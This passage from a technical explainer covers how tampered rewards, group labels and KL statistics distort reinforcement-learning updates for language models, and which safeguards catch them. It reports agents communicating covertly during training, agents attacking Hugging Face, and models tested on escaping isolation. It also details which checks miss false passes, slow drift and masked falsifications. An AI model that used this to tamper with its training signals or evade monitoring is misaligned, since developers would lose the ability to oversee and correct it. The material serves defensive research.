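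Timing also matters, because a rollout can't affect a sibling that has already finished. The trainer's treatment of failed runs matters too. If an overload makes siblings crash and the trainer records zeros for them, the baseline falls. If the trainer instead leaves the crashed runs out of the baseline, this source of credit disappears.

The model must also try the action during training. If it does so in one of every 1,000 rollouts, a batch of 1,024 contains about one example. If it does so in one of every million, an example appears about once every 1,000 updates. Rarity matters less when a common habit, such as retrying failed requests too quickly, has the same effect.

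Finally, the action must recur often enough for its small average benefit to outweigh chance. Suppose half of all rollouts pass and their results are otherwise independent. An RLOO advantage in a group of eight then has a standard deviation of about 0.53, more than ten times the 0.05 credit. The action would have to occur about 460 times before its average credit was two standard errors above zero, which would take several hundred updates at one example per batch. A larger effect on the siblings would require fewer examples. A bug fix or a change of environment before then could remove the effect.

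### Evidence from language-model training

No known published experiment shows a language model learning to interfere with its siblings' runs because this lowered their rewards. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) describes rare cases in which agents exchanged information through improvised channels during reinforcement learning, and says that training reinforced this behaviour. These cases are evidence that rollouts can affect each other in training, but the agents were helping one another. RLOO would penalize such help only if it benefited siblings more than the helper, and would not penalize help between rollouts for different prompts.

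METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that communicated with one another during an evaluation, not a training run.

A direct test would train the same agents on a shared resource, once with RLOO and once with a constant baseline, and compare how often they learned to slow one another down.

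## Which safeguards limit the effect, and what they miss

Developers can change how the trainer turns rewards into advantages so that one wrong reward has less effect on the other rollouts. They can also protect the reward records so that a wrong value is less likely to reach the trainer. The first approach works even when nobody knows which record is false, but it can only limit the effect of rewards that look unusual.

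### Replacing the mean with the median

A single extreme reward can move a group's mean a long way, but it hardly moves the median. Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, therefore computes the advantage as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{median}(r)}{\mathrm{MAD}(r)+\epsilon}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the rewards from their own median. The trainer generates one extra answer per prompt so that the group has an odd number of members. One answer then lies exactly at the median and has an advantage of zero, so the trainer leaves it out of the gradient.

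The formula also works for the earlier group of four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, in which someone changes the worst score to 1:

| True score | GRPO before | GRPO after | Median and MAD before | Median and MAD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, changed to 1 | −1.52 | 1.65 | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.17 | −0.99 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | −0.55 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.18 | −0.11 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

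With the median, the best answer keeps a positive advantage and the contrast between the untouched answers stays the same. But the altered answer gets an advantage of 4.5, far above 1.73, the most that GRPO can give in a group of four.

The median can also protect siblings from a wrong label. In the earlier example, when the answers that scored 4 and 7 exchanged groups, the answer that scored 3 got a negative advantage under GRPO. Under Kim's formula, its advantage stays at 0.5 because the exchange doesn't change the median or MAD of its group. But the answer that scored 7, which was the worst in its own group, now gets an advantage of 4.5.

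Kim designed the method for small groups, in which ordinary sampling makes the mean unreliable. He took 128 answers to each of 250 prompts, drew small subsets and counted how often an advantage's sign differed from its sign with all 128 answers. These sign flips were most common with two or four answers, and using the median reduced them. In a separate test, he reversed the signs of randomly chosen advantages during training. Reversing 5% of them lowered accuracy by about 4%. This is direct evidence that wrong signs do harm, although someone who tampers would not choose which signs to reverse at random.

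On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 78.90% to 83.54% with two training answers per prompt, and from 81.34% to 84.01% with four. With eight, the gain was only 0.07 points, and training took 7% longer. Part of the gain with two answers may come from the trainer generating a third, which GRPO does not do. None of these comparisons included a falsified reward.

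### Fixed scales and reward clipping

Dividing by a constant instead of the group's standard deviation, or not dividing at all, preserves the differences between untouched rollouts' advantages but does not limit the altered rollout's advantage. In the earlier example, the rewards run from 1 to 8 and the lowest is recorded as 1,000. Dividing by 2.29, the standard deviation before the change, keeps the difference between the advantages of the answers that scored 8 and 2 at 2.62. But the altered answer's advantage is 380, and its siblings' advantages lie between −56 and −53. Subtracting the median instead of the mean brings the siblings' advantages back to between −1.53 and 1.09 but raises the altered answer's to 434.

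Li, Tian and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for any formula that subtracts a robust reference value from each reward and divides every resulting distance by the same scale. As the false reward grows, the altered rollout's advantage grows without limit unless the scale grows too, and a scale large enough to keep that advantage bounded shrinks the siblings' advantages to zero. A formula that avoids both problems must therefore change the extreme distance itself.

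Reward clipping limits the effect crudely, by replacing any reward outside fixed bounds with the nearest bound. With bounds of 0 and 10, the recorded reward of 1,000 becomes 10. GRPO then gives the altered answer an advantage of 1.75, and the advantages of the answers that scored 8 and 2 differ by 2.40, close to the original 2.62. The trainer has to clip rewards before it computes their mean and standard deviation. Clipping the advantages afterwards would reduce the altered answer's advantage but would not restore the difference between the other two, which the inflated standard deviation has already shrunk.

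The bounds must also be wide enough for every legitimate score from every prompt, so they allow large changes within a single group. In the mathematics run of Li, Tian and colleagues, the standard deviation was 1.165 overall but 0.165 in a typical group. Bounds three overall standard deviations from the mean would let someone move a score at the mean by 3.5, which is 21 times the typical group's standard deviation.

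### Bounded credit and the contamination test

Li, Tian and colleagues combine a robust reference with a smooth limit on each reward's distance from it. To find the reference, the trainer divides the rewards into blocks, computes a centre for each block in a way that limits the pull of any single reward, and combines the centres by a method related to the median. It then transforms each distance $u$ from the reference:

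$$\chi_\kappa(u)=\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}}$$

The result never exceeds $\kappa$ in size. With $\kappa=1$, a distance of 0.165 becomes 0.163, so ordinary differences barely change, while a distance of 4.66 becomes 0.978 and 18.64 becomes 0.999. Finally, the trainer divides the transformed distances by their root mean square, which gives what Li, Tian and colleagues call bounded credit.

They tested the formula on rewards that a reward model had assigned to answers by Qwen3-4B-Base. They selected 5,000 groups at even intervals from 16,704 saved groups of 16 answers. They shifted one reward at a time, up or down, by between 0.5 and 16 overall standard deviations, and left the other 15 unchanged. For each formula, they measured how much the scale grew and how much of the contrast between the untouched answers remained, relative to the same formula's output without the shift.

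| Shift, in overall standard deviations | Formula | Growth of the scale | Share of contrast kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ordinary normalization | 6.918 times | 0.145 |
| 4 | Bounded credit | 1.881 times | 0.529 |
| 16 | Ordinary normalization | 27.400 times | 0.036 |
| 16 | Robust reference only | 28.194 times | 0.035 |
| 16 | Bounded credit | 1.911 times | 0.520 |

(The values are medians over the groups.)

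A shift of four overall standard deviations is 4.66 points, or about 28 times the standard deviation of a typical group. For such a group, the variance formula for an altered reward gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.165^2+\tfrac{15}{256}\cdot 4.66^2}\approx 1.14$, which is 6.9 times its normal value, so the formula predicts the measured result for ordinary normalization. Bounded credit does about as well at 16 standard deviations as at four because the transformed distance has nearly reached its limit at both sizes.

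The robust reference alone did not help with contrast, because the scale still grew as much as before. The reference itself moved by only 0.060 overall standard deviations under the largest shift, compared with 1.000 for the mean.

Even bounded credit loses almost half the contrast and still rewards the altered answer. In a typical group with an upward shift of 4.66 points, the altered answer's advantage would be about 3.3, compared with 3.8 under ordinary normalization. The transformation preserves the order of the rewards, so the highest recorded reward always gets the highest advantage. It does almost nothing for a modest change. In the group of four above, with one block and $\kappa=1$, the best answer would still get a negative advantage of −0.09, compared with −0.11 under GRPO.

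Li, Tian and colleagues did not retrain any model in this test, so it shows how the advantages change but not what a model would learn from them. Their separate training experiments used no falsified rewards. In those experiments, they compared their full method with GSPO, which limits the probability ratio of a whole answer rather than of each token. The full method also makes that ratio more robust, and its average score was higher than GSPO's in all 20 combinations of model, reward and mathematics benchmark.

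Bounded credit alone accounts for little of this improvement. With the reward model and Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised the average over five benchmarks by 1.00 point, compared with 3.97 for the full method. Two-thirds of that point came from a 30-question competition, where the model solved one more question on average. The score fell on one of the other benchmarks.

### Why a false pass gets through

All these formulas react to outlier rewards, but in a pass/fail run a false 1 has the same value as a true one. The table uses the earlier group of eight, where one answer is correct and tampering changes the grader's score for a wrong answer from 0 to 1.

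| Formula | True success | False success | Each other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.646 → 1.732 | −0.378 → 1.732 | −0.378 → −0.577 |
| GRPO after clipping rewards to between 0 and 1 | 2.646 → 1.732 | −0.378 → 1.732 | −0.378 → −0.577 |
| Bounded credit with one block | 2.646 → 1.732 | −0.378 → 1.732 | −0.378 → −0.577 |
| Mean subtracted, no division | 0.875 → 0.75 | −0.125 → 0.75 | −0.125 → −0.25 |
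| Median subtracted, no division | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |

Clipping has no effect because 1 is a permitted reward. Bounded credit gives the same values as GRPO if the constant that limits a reward's influence on the centre equals $\kappa$, as it did in the contamination test. All successes then share one advantage and all failures another, the advantages sum to zero, and their mean square is 1. Only one pair of values meets these conditions for a given share of successes. More blocks would change the values, but the true and the false success would still get the same advantage. With only eight rewards, the blocks also cannot protect against a wholly corrupted block and a corrupted reward inside a sound block at the same time, which Li, Tian and colleagues show takes at least nine rewards.

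Subtracting the median protects the siblings here, because most answers fail with or without the false success. The false success still becomes as likely to be repeated as the true one. The protection ends abruptly when successes and failures are nearly balanced. In a group of nine with four successes, the median is 0. One false success moves it to 1, so the advantage of each true success drops from 1 to 0 and that of each remaining failure drops from 0 to −1.

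Kim divides by the MAD, which is zero in an odd-sized pass/fail group because more than half the rewards equal the median. This leaves only the constant $\epsilon$ to divide by. With a constant of 0.0001, the value in Lambert's sample code, a lone success would get an advantage of 10,000. Rewards with several components can avoid this if more than half of a group's totals differ from the median.

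### A rare correct answer is also an outlier

Robust formulas limit the influence of unusual rewards, but on hard prompts a correct answer is also unusual. Winsorizing, a common way to handle outliers, replaces the most extreme value with the next one. In the group of eight rewards that contained a 1,000, winsorizing the top reward would replace the 1,000 with 8 and restore the contrast. In a pass/fail group with one success, it would replace the only 1 with a 0, and the model would learn nothing from the group. Hard prompts would lose nearly all their signal, because most of their mixed groups have only one success.

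Bounded credit is a milder safeguard because it never changes the order of the rewards, but it barely distinguishes a very good answer from an extraordinary one. A larger $\kappa$ preserves that difference but also lets a false reward have a larger effect. For rewards with a known range, Li, Tian and colleagues suggest a $\kappa$ above that range, which makes both the distortion and the protection small.

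The argument that effects on siblings cancel on average is also harder to apply to robust formulas, because the reference usually includes the rollout's own reward. Li, Tian and colleagues describe a version that computes both the reference and the scale from the siblings alone, which restores the condition for an unbiased baseline. The bounded transformation then breaks that condition, so a developer cannot fully combine bounding with an unbiased baseline.

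No calculation on the rewards alone can distinguish the reward for a rare correct answer from a false reward of the same size. Telling them apart requires rechecking the answer or being confident that nobody could have changed the recorded reward.

### Keeping labels and rewards out of reach

The group label is the easiest record to protect because the trainer creates it. When the trainer requests a rollout, it can keep the label in its own table, send out only a random request number, and look up the label when the answer returns. The agent and the code that runs it never handle the label, so they can't assign a rollout to another group. This safeguard doesn't replace rollouts that a timeout has removed. It also doesn't stop the dishonest node in the experiments of Blagoev and colleagues, because that node's answers carried the right labels.

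Protecting a reward takes more steps:

1. The grader starts after the rollout has ended, on a machine that no rollout can reach, and uses its own clean copy of the tests.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the answer, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text.
3. It signs the reward, the fingerprint and the request number together with a secret key and writes them to storage that does not allow changes.
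4. The trainer verifies the signature before it uses the reward.

The signature has to cover the fingerprint and the request number, or someone could copy a genuine score of 1 from another rollout's record. If a developer later finds that a test machine was overloaded, the grader adds a second record and keeps the first.

These steps protect a reward only after the grader has produced it. A weak grader's mistake still gets a valid signature. So does a failure that one rollout causes in another by slowing down a shared server, because the record of the failure is accurate. Preventing such interference requires isolating rollouts from each other and giving each its own share of computing capacity.

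After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, reduced standing access privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Removing a shared service also removes one route by which a rollout can affect its siblings. A significant number of OpenAI's workloads were still on hold in mid-August, and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation it covered.

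OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three layers of isolation for research runs: sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate the workload from the underlying computer, and network boundaries that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI regularly tests this isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) lists communication across isolated tasks and escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings.

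OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, also proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation that covers such safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star".

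The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* include write-once storage for agent transcripts, attack tests on every service a model could touch during training, and alerts that can pause a run automatically. Write-once transcripts preserve evidence for an investigation and make it possible to regrade the answer the model actually gave. However, they don't protect the training update unless the trainer also keeps its rewards and labels in write-once storage.

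The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts whether the guidelines would be enough but thinks they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI implemented them fully. The guidelines are also voluntary. The UK's AI Security Institute argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself. It wants to help establish best practice without imposing requirements on developers.

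### Audits by sampling and by outsiders

Anthropic has committed to reviewing a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious inconsistencies with the constitution it has written for its Claude models, and to describing the process in its risk reports. Sampling suits that purpose because a fault in a grader or a guideline shows up in many records, but it is a poor way to find a single false reward. A random 1% sample has a 1% chance of including any particular record. Even if someone falsified 69 records, the chance that the sample includes at least one would be only about 50%.

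Regrading works better when the trainer chooses which answers to regrade. In the earlier batch of 1,024 groups on prompts with a 1% success rate, about 82 of the 8,192 answers pass. Regrading all the recorded successes would take 1% of the original grading effort and expose every false success that the original grader would have failed. An erased success is much harder to find because it could be any of some 8,110 recorded failures. On easy prompts, regrading the few recorded failures takes little effort and exposes erased successes, but false successes are harder to find.

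Outside auditors can help if they get the underlying records. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. Depending on the assessment, they can see model checkpoints, source code and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, also gets records of interventions in training and will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. With source code and training data, an assessor could check how the trainer computes advantages, but checking a particular update would also require that update's rewards and labels.

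### Recomputing statistics and rejecting readings

A trainer can protect a statistic by recomputing it from the stored data just before use. For the KL divergence, a separate program recomputes the average from the stored log-probabilities and compares it with the value about to enter the controller. This catches a change to the average but not a change to the log-probabilities themselves. The trainer can check those by running the policy and reference models again on a random sample of rollouts. One rollout is enough to detect the problem if every stored value is half what it should be, but if only one of 512 rollouts has a false value, a random sample of 64 has a one-in-eight chance of including it.

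The controller can also reject implausible readings. An estimate of −30 nats or lower for a single rollout should occur with probability at most $e^{-30}$, about one in ten trillion, so the controller can safely treat it as an error. High values need more judgement because a long rollout can produce them without tampering. The trainer could flag any rollout that supplies more than a tenth of the batch's total divergence. In the earlier example, where one rollout is at 620 nats and the other 511 average 6, the 620-nat rollout supplies 17%.

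Rejecting sudden jumps is most useful with Schulman and colleagues' rule, where one false reading can double or halve the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues' controller already limits the effect of any reading to about 1% at the usual settings, so rejection adds little there. Neither safeguard stops a false reading that changes slowly. If the reported divergence shrinks by 1% per update relative to the true one, it falls to half the true value after 69 updates without a sudden jump. Comparing reported values with recomputed ones would expose this drift.

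### Checks on each batch

Several checks need only arithmetic on records that the trainer already has, while others require another run of the grader or the model.

| Check before the update | What it protects | Faults it finds | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each group's rollouts and compare with the number requested | Label | Missing, duplicate or lone rollouts | Exchanges between complete groups |
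| Compare the fingerprint of each rollout's prompt with the group's | Label | Exchanged labels and shifted lists | Missing rollouts, and harmful answers with the right label |
| Rerun the grader on saved answers | Reward | Overwritten scores and many timeouts | Errors that the grader repeats |
| Recompute every advantage from rewards and labels | Statistic (mean and standard deviation) | Altered statistics and normalization over the wrong rollouts | False rewards and false labels |
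| Recompute the KL divergence | Statistic | False averages, and false log-probabilities in rerun rollouts | False values outside the sample |
| Leave out one rollout and compare the updates | Reward and label, indirectly | Rollouts with unusual influence | False passes, and several altered rollouts that hide one another |

Recomputed advantages have to follow the trainer's conventions exactly, including whether the standard deviation uses G or G − 1, or a strict comparison will report faults that don't exist. Checking that the advantages have mean zero and standard deviation one can't replace this comparison, because a group with a false reward passes that check.

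If the trainer discards every group that fails a completeness check, one crashed rollout in a group of eight removes what the model could have learned from the other seven. Regenerating the missing rollout avoids this but takes time, and a rollout that failed because the task is slow may fail again.

### Leaving one rollout out

The last check in the table measures influence directly. The trainer removes rollout $j$, recomputes the siblings' advantages and compares them with the ones it was about to use. Under RLOO, the change for sibling $i$ is

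$$A_i^{(-j)}-A_i=\frac{r_j-m_{ij}}{G-1}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the average reward of the rollouts other than $i$ and $j$. Repeating this for every rollout in a group of eight takes 56 small calculations and no additional gradients.

Leaving out one rollout at a time works well for detecting extreme rewards. In the group with rewards from 2 to 8 and one false reward of 1,000, the GRPO advantages of the best and worst untouched answers differ by only 0.018. Leaving out the false reward raises this difference to 3.0, while leaving out any other rollout barely changes it. Li, Tian and colleagues also recommend measuring this difference on saved batches. The trainer can apply the same check to a whole batch by recalculating the standard deviation without each advantage in turn. When one of 1,024 advantages is 100 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1, removing it makes the differences between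 the other whitened advantages 3.3 times as large.

Leaving out one rollout and recomputing the advantages identifies the records on which an update depends most, and these are the ones to regrade first. However, this check can't distinguish a false pass from a true one. If a group of eight has one true and one false success, leaving out either raises the other's GRPO advantage from 1.732 to 2.449. Leaving out a lone success removes all signal from the group, whether that success is true or false.

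Several false rewards can also hide one another, which statisticians call masking. Suppose the two worst of the eight answers each have a recorded reward of 1,000. The contrast between the answers that scored 8 and 3 is then 0.012. Leaving out one false reward raises it only to 0.014, because the other still inflates the standard deviation. Leaving out both raises it to 2.93. The trainer could test every pair, but there are 28 pairs in a group of eight and more than 500,000 in a batch of 1,024.

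Comparing the weight updates takes more computation than comparing advantages. The trainer needs a separate gradient for each rollout in a suspect group, which it can then combine using either set of advantages. The result is exact only for the first gradient step on a batch, before clipping and the optimizer's rescaling complicate how the update depends on the rollouts. A developer would probably do this only for the few groups in which comparing advantages has already found one rollout with unusual influence.
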